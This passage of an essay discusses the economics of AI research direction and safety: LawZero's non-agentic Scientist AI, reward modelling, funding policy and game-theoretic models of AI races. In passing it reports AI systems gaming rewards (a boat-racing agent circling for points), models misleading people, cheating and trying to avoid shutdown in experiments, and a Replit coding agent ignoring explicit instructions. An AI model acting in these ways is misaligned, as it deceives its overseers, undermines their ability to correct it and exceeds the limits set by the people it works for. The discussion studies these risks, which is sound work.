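LawZero says that its argument depends on assumptions, which it proposes to test by experiment. The argument covers only the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals, not misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues admit that a user could build such an agent by repeatedly asking what to do to achieve a goal, doing it and reporting the result. So even if the design works perfectly, its owners can undo its main safety property without retraining it.

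LawZero started with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that it had raised more than $35 million by August 2025. That is about a thirtieth of what LeCun's AMI Labs raised. In July 2026, LawZero announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources.

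This may be enough to test the idea on a small scale, but a useful guardrail would cost much more. Bengio says the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it watches, and he hopes donors, governments or AI companies will pay to train one at the scale of frontier models, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Each new agent raises that standard. Commercial work has also helped LawZero, which planned to start from openly available models. As a tool for scientists, Scientist AI wouldn't have to keep up with the best agents, because a good prediction about a disease is useful even if more capable agents exist.

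### Why customers want agents

Someone who buys a prediction still has to pay a person to act on it. OpenAI, Google and others are investing heavily in agents to create virtual employees, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. Bengio acknowledges that the prospect of quick profits and lower costs keeps most leading laboratories committed to agents (Infobae, *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución*, 2026). He and his colleagues add that governments want autonomous systems for military advantage.

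An agent's appeal to employers depends on how much checking it needs. Suppose a task takes an employee an hour and costs the employer $40. Advice that halves the time saves $20. An agent that does the whole task, with five minutes of checking, saves about $37 before the price of the software. But if the employee has to spend 40 minutes checking, the agent saves only $13, and the advice is the better purchase. A guardrail that reduces the need for checking could therefore sell well because it makes agents more valuable, while a system that replaces agents is harder to sell.

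The safety programmes have also been drawn toward agents. ARIA now designs its tools for "fleets of AI agents", and LawZero is researching agentic extensions of its predictor. According to TIME, Bengio says we don't have to choose between building agents and giving up AI's benefits. He may be right about much of science, where a reliable answer is very valuable, but many businesses want AI to carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

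If customers want agents because agents save labour, they would probably have wanted them whichever company had sold the first chatbot. In that case, the demand comes from present conditions rather than earlier choices, so it isn't path dependence in the strict sense. Early products may have created the demand sooner, but different products in 2020 would not have prevented it.

### What people feared in 2019

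Three years before ChatGPT, people interested in AI safety discussed online which choices in AI research might become locked in. The person who started the discussion struggled to think of good examples. One example was the programming language Python, which nearly everyone in machine learning used, although languages with stricter checks catch more errors. He considered this a minor danger.

His other example was the habit of training agents with reward functions, formulas that engineers write to score an agent's behaviour. It is hard to write a formula that captures what people want from a complicated task. He worried that researchers would get used to patching these formulas, that textbooks and software would support the habit, and that someone would eventually assemble a dangerous general agent this way. He thought it was probably safer to have agents imitate people, infer people's goals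 from their behaviour, or use reward modelling, in which agents learn from human judgements which behaviour to reward. But he expected researchers to switch quickly if DeepMind clearly showed that reward modelling was better.

Researchers did switch, though more because of ChatGPT, a commercial product, than because of a demonstration by DeepMind. ChatGPT's training relied on both imitation and reward modelling, so two of the methods that had seemed safer came into commercial use.

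The old worry has partly returned now that developers also reward models for passing automatic checks, because a program can pass a test without doing what its user wanted. LawZero considers training models through imitation and human approval dangerous in itself. The Python example looks even less serious than it did in 2019, because AI has made software easier to rewrite. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line toolkit, work that would have taken people an estimated 2–17 weeks.

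Another participant feared that AI designers would leave it to others to prevent misuse. Companies that sell access to their models do now train them to refuse some dangerous requests, and can cut off customers. A company that publishes a model's parameters gives up most of that control.

### Were language models a fortunate path?

In 2019 it was reasonable to expect that general AI would come from agents trained from scratch by reward, like DeepMind's game-playing programs. The reward is such an agent's only source of information about what people want. In 2016 OpenAI trained one on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it scored higher than human players without finishing the race.

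A language model's training data includes a lot of text about races and about what people mean when they ask someone to win one. Its developers can therefore give it instructions in ordinary words instead of expressing every human preference as a formula. This makes the model easier to align, which means getting it to pursue what its developers intend, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will do as it is told. Many models also reason in words before they act, so people can check the reasoning for signs of a bad plan, although it may not reflect everything that determines the model's behaviour.

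Commercial use then funded better ways to make models follow instructions. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated figure to do a backflip using about 900 human judgements of which of two attempts looked better. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, and in 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which was over a hundred times larger. Because the training made models more useful, companies had a reason to invest in it even without a special concern for safety.

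It also shows why differential technological development is hard to apply to AI. People who cared about safety helped invent reward modelling, which made chatbots easier to control and good enough to sell. ChatGPT's success then intensified the race to build more powerful systems.

People may also prefer an answer because it flatters them. LawZero argues that a model trained by imitation can pick up human drives, such as the wish to survive, and that one trained for approval may learn to please people by deceiving them. Models have misled people, cheated and tried to avoid shutdown, but TIME noted in 2025 that this had happened almost entirely in contrived experiments. One exception was a coding agent from the start-up Replit, which ignored explicit instructions. More serious incidents with agents followed in 2026.

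The evidence that language models are easier to instruct is good for everyday tasks, where millions of people can see the results. It is much weaker for a model capable enough to escape supervision. The advantage may also shrink as developers add more reward-based training, because more of the model's behaviour comes from whatever earned the reward. Researchers could test this by giving copies of one model different amounts of such training and comparing how often the copies cheat.

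Nobody has trained an agent from scratch that is as generally capable as today's language models, so the claim that language models were the safer path compares them with a system that doesn't exist. The comparison with Scientist AI is easier because a laboratory could train one copy of an openly available model by LawZero's method and another in the usual way, then test which is more honest and how much useful work each can do.

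## Why would firms leave promising directions unexplored, and what would widen the search?

A company may turn down a research direction because it expects it to fail, but it may also turn down one it expects to succeed if most of the benefit would go to others. Suppose a company is choosing between two lines of research that cost the same. Line A earns the company 10. Line B earns it 6 and opens up later work worth 20, of which the company keeps a tenth. The company compares 10 with 6 + 2 = 8 and chooses A, even though B is worth 6 + 20 = 26 to society as a whole and A is worth only 10.

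The company would make this choice whatever had happened before, so it isn't path dependence in the strict sense. But it can lead to lock-in if each year's work on A adds to the tools and skills that favour A the next year.

### Work that others will overtake

*Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2012) explains why firms may do too little work on technologies that people will need later. A better petrol engine sells at once, but in the 1990s a better electric car earned little until demand arrived. By then somebody else would probably have improved on it, often without paying the original inventor.

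In his simplest model, a scientist divides her time between the technology now in use and its possible successor, over two periods. Let p be the chance that the successor takes over in the second period, and v the chance that somebody else improves on her invention before then. If one period's sales are worth 1, a successful invention earns her:

current technology: 1 + (1 − p)(1 − v)

successor: p(1 − v)

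If p is 50% and v is 80%, a success in the current technology pays her 1.1 and a success in its successor pays her 0.1, a ratio of eleven to one. Society also gains when other people build on her work. If their improvement adds a quarter to its value, the two inventions are worth 1.6 and 0.6 to society, a ratio of less than three to one. As v approaches 100%, her reward for working on the successor falls to zero, although society would still benefit if she spent some time on it.

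In Acemoglu's full model, all researchers work on the current technology. This is inefficient only if technologies change often enough, since a successor that nobody will need isn't worth preparing. Under this model, the problem would be worse in fast-moving fields like AI, where rivals overtake an invention quickly.

Acemoglu proposes a varied research workforce as a partial remedy. Some people are better at the neglected work, more optimistic about it or less interested in money, and they will do it even when it pays badly. A field loses this benefit if it recruits only people who agree with its main approach.

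Samuel Kortum, another economist, doubts that fear of being overtaken holds researchers back. In *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"* (Kortum, 2012), he suggests that electric cars lacked good batteries because too few people worked on batteries to learn from one another. More competitors might have attracted researchers instead of driving them away. He calls this speculative. If he is right, many small grants to isolated researchers will achieve little, and a funder should support one group large enough to make progress.

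### Crowding into "hot" areas

Researchers may also pick worthwhile problems but put too many teams on the same one. Suppose two teams can each work on a problem worth 100 or on one worth 40. A team working alone has a 40% chance of success. Two teams on the same problem have a 50% chance between them, because they largely duplicate each other's work. If both choose the more valuable problem, each can expect half of 50, or 25. A team that switched could expect only 16, so neither does. Their combined expected value is 50, while one team on each problem would have 40 + 16 = 56. The second team on the more valuable problem adds only 10 to the total, and the other 15 it expects to receive would otherwise have gone to the first team.

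*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) argues that competing firms put too much research into "hot" areas and too little into others. An area is hot in the paper's model if it has a high expected return per researcher, so it may consist of easy, minor improvements. The paper also describes two losses that build up over time. The first comes from rushing. A valuable problem that nobody solves this year will still be there next year, so society can wait, but a team that waits may lose it to a rival. The second comes from switching, because when one team solves a problem, all the others working on it have to pay to move to something new.

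Hopenhayn and Squintani use a standard model of patent races and an assumed spread of problem values to calculate that the best allocation of research effort could be worth up to about 20% more than the competitive one. This figure excludes losses over time, which they think could be far larger. The calculation is illustrative and doesn't measure any actual industry.

In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, better patents would not widen the search, because inventors already receive the full value of their inventions. Since a patent covers only a solution, nobody owns the unsolved problem or can limit how many people work on it. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest using levies on patent profits to subsidise less profitable areas.

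The argument holds only if teams duplicate each other's work or researchers have difficulty switching problems. If a second team always doubled the chance of success and researchers could switch without difficulty, it would be efficient for all of them to work on the best problem and then move to the next. In AI, secrecy makes duplication more likely because each frontier developer has to repeat steps its rivals have already taken.

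### Races to quick results

*The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) combines racing between firms with the problem in the example of lines A and B. A company that starts with a difficult project may find that a rival has finished the easy one, so it does the easy one first. It makes little difference to society which company finishes the easy project, but the more valuable one has to wait. Klinger and colleagues cite evidence of this from the Covid-19 pandemic, when many small, inexperienced firms rushed to test existing drugs. This may have discouraged others from developing vaccines, which were harder to produce but more useful.

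Companies can also err in the other direction. Bryan and Lemus find that firms take on difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value. An AI company might therefore prefer a method that requires an enormous training run, which few rivals can copy, to a simple idea that anyone could use after reading about it.

### Why a general subsidy can make things worse

Governments often support research through tax credits or grants that treat all directions alike. The effect on the choice between A and B depends on how the policy works:

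| Policy | Company's payoff from A | Company's payoff from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | A |
| Grant of 4 for any project | 14 | 12 | A |
| Bonus of 50% on everything the inventor earns | 15 | 12 | A |
| Grant of 3 for B only | 10 | 11 | B |
| Inventor keeps a quarter of the later work | 10 | 11 | B |

The general grant leaves A ahead by 2, and the bonus increases its lead to 3. Speed can make the bias worse, because a company that can finish two projects like A in the time B takes collects the general grant twice. A subsidy may also attract rivals who build on B sooner. If they cut the inventor's share of the later work from a tenth to a twentieth, B is worth only 7 before the grant.

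Klinger and colleagues conclude from Bryan and Lemus's model that untargeted subsidies strengthen the incentive to race. An earlier abstract of Bryan and Lemus's paper, quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), said that common policies such as patents and prizes could leave society worse off than no policy. The published abstract says only that they may fail.

Governments that can't judge quality often base subsidies on the number of patents, and *Haste Makes Waste* models how this pushes companies towards cheap, minor inventions. Several Chinese provinces set numerical targets for patents. The slides for *Haste Makes Waste?* show the number of patents in China rising while their quality fell, and the study aims to measure how much of each change the subsidies caused.

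The grant for B alone works much better, since it costs 3 and brings society an extra 16. Giving the inventor a larger share of the returns from later work also changes the inventor's choice, but later inventors pay for it. Acemoglu points out that a patent system that rewarded every contribution would make laser companies pay royalties to Einstein's heirs.

It is hard to know which line is B. According to Bryan and Lemus, an efficient policy must consider inventions that companies could have made but didn't. A government can see the 10 that A produced, but nobody has seen the 26 that B would have produced. If the later work were worth 2 instead of 20, B would be worth only 8 to society. A grant of 4 for B would still raise the company's payoff to 10.2 and lead it to choose B, even though A is worth more.

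### What funders have tried

Publicly funded computing makes unusual ideas cheaper to test without making the government choose among them. In 2023 a US federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers computing power and data. The National Science Foundation and its partners began a pilot in January 2024 and have since supported several hundred projects. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips.

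These programmes help universities, but free computing is itself a general subsidy. Researchers who need high benchmark scores may use it to train the same kinds of model as everyone else. It also doesn't help methods that run badly on Nvidia's chips. A funder could reserve some of the computing time for methods that few companies use, and support new hardware separately. Britain's research agency ARIA has a £42 million programme to find much cheaper ways of doing AI computation.

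Prizes let the funder choose a goal and leave the method open. In 2025, the ARC Prize offered $700,000 to any team that scored 85% on its second set of puzzles, but nobody came close. Its top research award, for the paper on a very small network, was $50,000, a cheap way to draw attention to an unusual idea. But prizes need a clear test, and the money comes too late for teams that can't finance the work themselves. So they are better suited to ideas that a small team can test in a year or two than to a new kind of computer.

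Government agencies can pay for research in advance and wait longer for results than firms can. In 2018 the American defence research agency DARPA announced that it would spend more than $2 billion on AI that could reason about context and explain itself, abilities it considered beyond the machine learning of the time. The best-known advances in reasoning since then have come from companies' language models, though some of DARPA's other projects may still prove useful.

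The Computing Community Consortium, a group of American computer scientists supported by the National Science Foundation, wants more funding of this kind. Its report, *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025), draws on discussions with AI researchers and describes six directions:

- neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules
- neuromorphic AI, which uses brain-like hardware
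- embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world
- multi-agent AI, in which specialised systems work together
- human-centred AI, which is designed from the start to understand and work with people
- quantum AI, which uses quantum computers

Jensen and colleagues chose directions that seemed possible, though not necessarily likely, and that came with some idea of how to pursue them. They argue that the government supported several approaches for decades, including neural networks, without knowing that neural networks would succeed. They recommend lasting federal support, including research institutes where people from different disciplines can work together for years. Such support would also provide the critical mass that Kortum thinks neglected technologies lack.

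Jensen and colleagues give no budget and don't rank the six directions. Most of these researchers work at universities, which would receive much of the money. Some of the directions need public support less than others. The report cites a multi-agent research system built by Anthropic, and private investors have since put large sums into world models and brain-inspired hardware. The case for public support may be stronger for human-centred AI, which Jensen and colleagues think would require rebuilding AI systems around social understanding, with help from psychologists and biologists. A company has little reason to pay for that while a better interface to its existing model sells well.

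### Reviewing rules

Funding unusual work helps less if reviewers reject the results. In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) argues that reviewers judge new methods by the standards of the old ones, and that grant panels ask for early results, which are easier to produce with established methods. He supports this with historical examples rather than measurements.

Some AI conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more papers. The rule is meant to share the work fairly, but Lu and colleagues use a simulation to show how it could narrow a field. Of their 100 simulated scientists, five submit an average of 20 papers per round and the rest submit two. If everyone is equally likely to review, those five do 5% of the reviewing. Under the strictest version of the rule, they do about a third. Because reviewers in the simulation prefer work like their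 own, accepted papers cluster around fewer topics. Lu and colleagues call the model an illustration, not a prediction. A conference could reduce the risk by capping how many reviews each author does per topic, or by reserving some places for papers on which reviewers strongly disagree.

There is better evidence for longer grants that tolerate failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, funds biologists for several years at a time and accepts early failures. In 2011, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared these biologists with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The charity's scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and seemed more willing to explore new subjects. This may partly be because the charity chose people well, and biology differs from AI. Still, a funder could copy these grant terms without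 predicting which method will succeed.

### Objections to widening the search

Funders may choose badly. Cheang and Pennington, writing in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*, argue that central authorities lack the knowledge to steer innovation, and that trying to steer it interferes with learning by trial and error. They don't favour leaving everything to the market either. The history of AI supports their caution, since ARPA (now DARPA) helped to narrow the field by backing symbolic AI. Several independent funders would be safer than one large programme because they would be less likely to all make the same mistake.

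Some alternatives may not need help. *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation* (Donald, 2025) finds that clean energy can catch up without a massive government push if it benefits enough from knowledge developed for other technologies. Many alternatives to language models already use the same chips and programming tools, so they could catch up this way too. Neuromorphic hardware is less likely to, because it can't use as much of what companies have built.

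Spreading researchers across more directions could also slow progress on the best one. This is a serious objection if a field is small or its researchers learn a lot from one another. The objection is weaker where a direction is already crowded, because each additional researcher contributes less. Companies already spend so much on the main approach that a $100 million public programme for alternatives would barely affect it, unless the programme hired away people who are very hard to replace.

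People also disagree about whether slower progress would be bad. It would delay new medicines and other benefits but allow more time to deal with the dangers. A wider search isn't a reliable way to slow AI down, because one of the neglected directions might be faster. The possibility of harm isn't always a reason to diversify, either. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models two competing research paths and finds reasons to "double down" on a potentially harmful technology instead. In many of his scenarios, making companies liable for harm works better than restricting research in advance.

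### When is an alternative worth its price?

Suppose keeping a research group together costs $30 million a year, and each year there is a 2% chance that the field will turn out to need the group's approach. If the group has broken up by then, rebuilding it will take five years, and each year of delay will cost society $1 billion. The expected benefit of keeping the group is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million a year, well above the cost. If a new group could catch up in one year, the expected benefit would be only $20 million a year, and the support would not be worthwhile.

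The time needed to restart a neglected line of research matters as much as its promise. Researchers can quickly revive a method that is well described in papers and runs on ordinary chips, but they need longer if it depends on special equipment or on skills that people learn only by working together. A funder should also count only the work that private investors wouldn't have done anyway, and compare its value with other uses of the money.

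Nobody can know that the probability is 2%, but in the five-year example the support is worth its cost if the probability exceeds 0.6%. Past successes are a poor guide to this number. Acemoglu warns that even several cases in which more variety would have produced better results don't show that it was worth choosing at the time, because one must also count the neglected ideas that would have failed. Trials can provide better evidence. A funder could agree with the group in advance to test its method at several sizes, and to end the support if the method falls further behind the standard one at each larger size.

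## Why might competition lead to too little safety?

A company may neglect safety because other people would suffer most of the harm, just as it may neglect a research direction because other people would get most of the benefit. Suppose three more months of testing a new model would cost its developer $500 million in profit and prevent an expected $2 billion of harm, a tenth of which would fall on the developer. The developer would lose $500 million to avoid $200 million of harm to itself, so it releases the model without the extra testing. Much of the $500 million would have gone to rivals, so the delay would have cost society less than it cost the developer.

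Two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment, apply this argument to AI. The 2026 edition points out that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals. It gives fake intimate images as an example of harm to people who neither make nor buy the product. The 2025 edition cites theory and studies of other industries in which highly competitive firms tend to underinvest in safety when a product is expensive to develop, is cheap to supply to another customer, and gains value as more people use it. It holds that the AI market meets all three conditions, although the last is doubtful for chatbots, whose users don't need to be on the same system. It also acknowledges a lack of direct studies of safety investment in AI.

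### A model of an AI race

In a race, the advantage of being first is so large that each developer gives up something else to gain speed. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

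A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team doesn't mind who wins if its enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1. µ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

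In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n when there are n equal teams. No team wants to change its choice when these effects balance:

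s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

If two teams with µ and e both equal to 1 start with complete safety, cutting safety by 0.01 adds 0.01 to a team's expected payoff by improving its chance of winning, and subtracts 0.005 by raising the risk of disaster. Both teams therefore cut, and they stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain has also fallen to 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50%. Each team still wins half the time, as with complete safety, but its expected payoff has dropped from 0.5 to 0.25. With five teams, each has less to lose because it will probably not win, so safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80%.

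The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always helps in this model, but knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses its safety level according to its lead over the second team. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

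More teams usually mean more danger, except in a race where ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five, because the best of five teams is more likely to be strong enough to win safely.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest favouring research approaches in which a team gains little by taking risks, which corresponds to a higher µ in their model. If µ were 2 instead of 1, two hostile teams that knew neither their own capability nor each other's would choose complete safety. The choice of technology can therefore affect how dangerous a race becomes, although nobody has measured µ for language models or their alternatives.

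The percentages are not forecasts, because the teams choose once, can't slow down later, and have no customers or regulators. The assumption of a single winner has also fit AI poorly so far, since several companies have sold leading models at the same time. It would fit better if one future system gave its owner a lead that nobody could close.

### What changes when rivals can wait?

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper, models two states competing over a technology. Each state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker, safer one. In the model, a disaster harms both states and is worse for each than losing the competition.

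Under these rules, safety research can increase the danger, an effect economists call risk compensation. In one example with low enmity, the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. If the powerful version has a 21% chance, the states can hold back and use only the weaker one when neither is ahead. If research cuts the 21% to 16%, both states deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage, so the risk of each attempt when neither is ahead rises from 5% to 16%.

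Sharing safety knowledge is most likely to help when enmity is high, because rivals may already be using their most dangerous versions. When enmity is low, a safety improvement must be larger to reduce overall risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes delay sharing partial results, or work on making the weaker version safer so that states choose it instead. But applying this advice to AI companies that already sell their most capable models would do harm, since withholding a safety method would leave the products in use more dangerous.

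Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. A competitor that is very far behind gives up. One that is only moderately behind and badly wants to win may deploy an immature technology because it has little other chance, but would become more careful if it caught up. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, a close rival makes the leader less safe. The results differ because Armstrong's teams can't wait for safer technology.

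People behave somewhat like these laggards in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses the same game to test language models, gives the rules. In each round, a player either moves one step safely, at a cost, or moves one and a half steps and raises the risk of a setback. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the leader takes a prize. Players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe move more often, but they also responded to their opponent's previous choices. This supports the race models' assumptions about psychology, though the experimenters built the trade-off between speed and safety into the game.

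Theorists disagree about whether a large enough danger would stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it would not. Every player suffers equally from a catastrophe, so its size cancels out of each player's choice to deploy or wait. For example, a company that expects a rival to release an equally dangerous system next week gains no protection by waiting.

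This result fails if waiting makes the eventual system safer. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The chance of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Here, the firms are more willing to hold back if the danger is greater, safety research is faster, or they care more about future profits. But they can still race even when safety research advances almost as fast as their top speed.

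*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a race could shorten the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories would take 18 months. A common limit on the computing they devote to research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would extend this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

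The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusted how strongly speed affects the chance of winning until the laboratories in his model chose that pace. He finds that impatience and the harm that laboratories impose on one another explain less than a tenth of their unwillingness to wait another month, so the rest must come from the prize for winning. This shows how highly companies would have to value first place to race that fast, but it doesn't show that they do.

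Gan also finds that complete openness would slow the laboratories to the coordinated pace, because nobody could get ahead if everyone published discoveries at once. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how far their rivals have got but not how they did it, so the two results don't conflict. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some research private. Stafford and colleagues warn that openness can give a competitor that was hopelessly behind a reason to take risks.

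### Why might companies invest in safety anyway?

Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a company selling an unsafe product may lose customers, face lawsuits or provoke regulation, but that these incentives weaken if buyers can't judge safety or if the harm falls on outsiders. They add that some developers may misjudge their own interests, either because they wrongly believe they can ignore safety risks or because they care too much about their position relative to others. Correcting the second mistake would amount to reducing enmity in Armstrong's model.

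Safety work can also improve the product, as reward modelling did for chatbots. In such cases, companies don't have to choose between speed and safety, at least until they have made the most useful improvements.

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm to outsiders, but a company can't pay more than it has. If it is worth $50 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. Its expected payment is at most 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, so even strict liability makes it account for only a twentieth of the expected damage. Insurance requirements could raise that share, but only as far as insurers are willing to provide coverage.

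*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how competition can increase safety. In the paper's example, one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation. Each agency can collect more data to make its chatbot safer, which lowers its costs and lets it take business from the others.

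In Tsoy's equations, when one of two firms with closely substitutable products (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) lowers its costs, the other loses 40 sales for every 100 the first gains. The first firm ignores its rival's loss, so it invests more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

The result is less reassuring about the company that provides the model, which may invest too little in safety. Its safety work helps every agency, but it recovers only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates. Frontier developers are often in this position. Tsoy also assumes that better safety training never makes a model less useful, and he leaves out catastrophic risks. His argument is therefore strongest for frequent, visible faults whose harm falls on the firms that use the model.

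### What happened in other fields?

The owner of a polluting car usually wants it to pass its emissions test, while other people breathe the exhaust. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million of these tests from more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The higher pass rates could in principle be due to cleaner cars in areas with more facilities, but the loss of customers suggests why a facility would be lenient.

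Car makers seem to respond to competition in a similar way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that compared emissions on the road with standards, prices and the number of similar models on sale. In that study, fiercer competition was associated with more cheating.

Bennett and colleagues expect the problem to be worst where firms can't compete freely on price, because a lenient test is then one of the few ways a garage can attract customers. AI companies can cut prices or improve their models, so they may have less need to relax safeguards to win customers.

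Scientists race for credit rather than sales. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. A public database records when teams worked on the same structure and how well each result fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein used facts known before the work began to predict how many citations each structure would attract, then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

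The promising structures were 60% more likely than the less promising ones to be the subject of a race. Teams finished them more than two months faster, and the structures' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a normal distribution, the average promising structure was worse than about three-quarters of the less promising ones.

Hill and Stein tested whether important protein structures were solved less well because they were harder to solve. They looked at government-funded groups whose task was to cover many kinds of protein and who cared less about publishing first. In these groups, quality fell less as importance rose, which suggests that difficulty was not the whole explanation. They also ran a survey experiment that varied how competitive a project appeared. Researchers in several fields expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks when they thought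 they had many rivals.

Competitors can rush even when the prize for winning isn't enormous. Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) finds that teams that lose a race receive 21% fewer citations and are less likely to publish in top journals. Scientists still rush, even though this loss is far smaller than the total defeat that some AI race models assume.

Later teams made up most of the lost quality, usually by doing a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $2.3–6.6 billion since 1971, based on $120,000 for a typical structure. AI developers can also correct many faults after release, but that doesn't help if the first failure does irreversible damage.

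Evidence from airlines suggests that financial pressure, more than competition itself, reduces safety. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident rates of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins in the previous year. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs. The study controlled for flight length, foreign and Alaskan routes, experience and changes over time. An increase of one standard deviation in the margin, or 7.6 percentage points, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42.

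The basic estimate fell just short of statistical significance. But when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, the effect was larger and more certain. This makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety. The effect was strongest among the smaller airlines in the study, and there was no clear effect on accidents among the largest.

Rose found no rise in accident risk after the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, although they could then compete much more freely. Federal inspectors still enforced safety rules, and passengers and insurers had reasons to avoid dangerous airlines.

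BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports a more complicated link between profits and safety in Madsen's later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were least likely when an airline's results were much better or much worse than in its recent past. An airline close to its profit target may be tempted to cut safety spending to reach it, though Madsen doubts that managers do this consciously. If this applies to AI, the most dangerous time could be just before a company reaches an important target, rather than when it is furthest behind.

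### When does competition lower care?

Competition makes companies less careful when customers don't want safety precautions or can't tell whether a company has taken them, and when other people bear the harm. The effect is worse if being late is expensive and a company that has fallen behind can still catch up by taking risks. Competition may instead improve safety when faults harm customers who can easily change suppliers.

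AI companies face both situations. A business notices when a coding agent deletes its files, and can buy a different agent. But someone who wants help with fraud prefers a model with weak safeguards, much as a driver with a polluting car prefers a lenient test. Customers have even less evidence to judge by when the danger is a rare catastrophe. Rose counted accidents of all kinds partly because fatal ones were too infrequent for precise estimates, even with thirty years of data, and nobody has a comparable record for the most capable AI systems.

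If this is right, competing AI companies will spend heavily on making their products reliable and too little on protecting outsiders and preventing rare disasters. A company's total safety budget can't show whether this is happening, because it may combine both kinds of work.

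## Have AI companies invested too little in safety?

In economic terms, a company invests too little in safety if another dollar or week of safety work would benefit society more than it costs. Too little can also mean less than the company promised, or less than its own leaders' estimates of the danger would justify. Promises are the easiest of these standards to check, but keeping or breaking one doesn't show whether a company invested enough, because the promise may have been too modest or extravagant.

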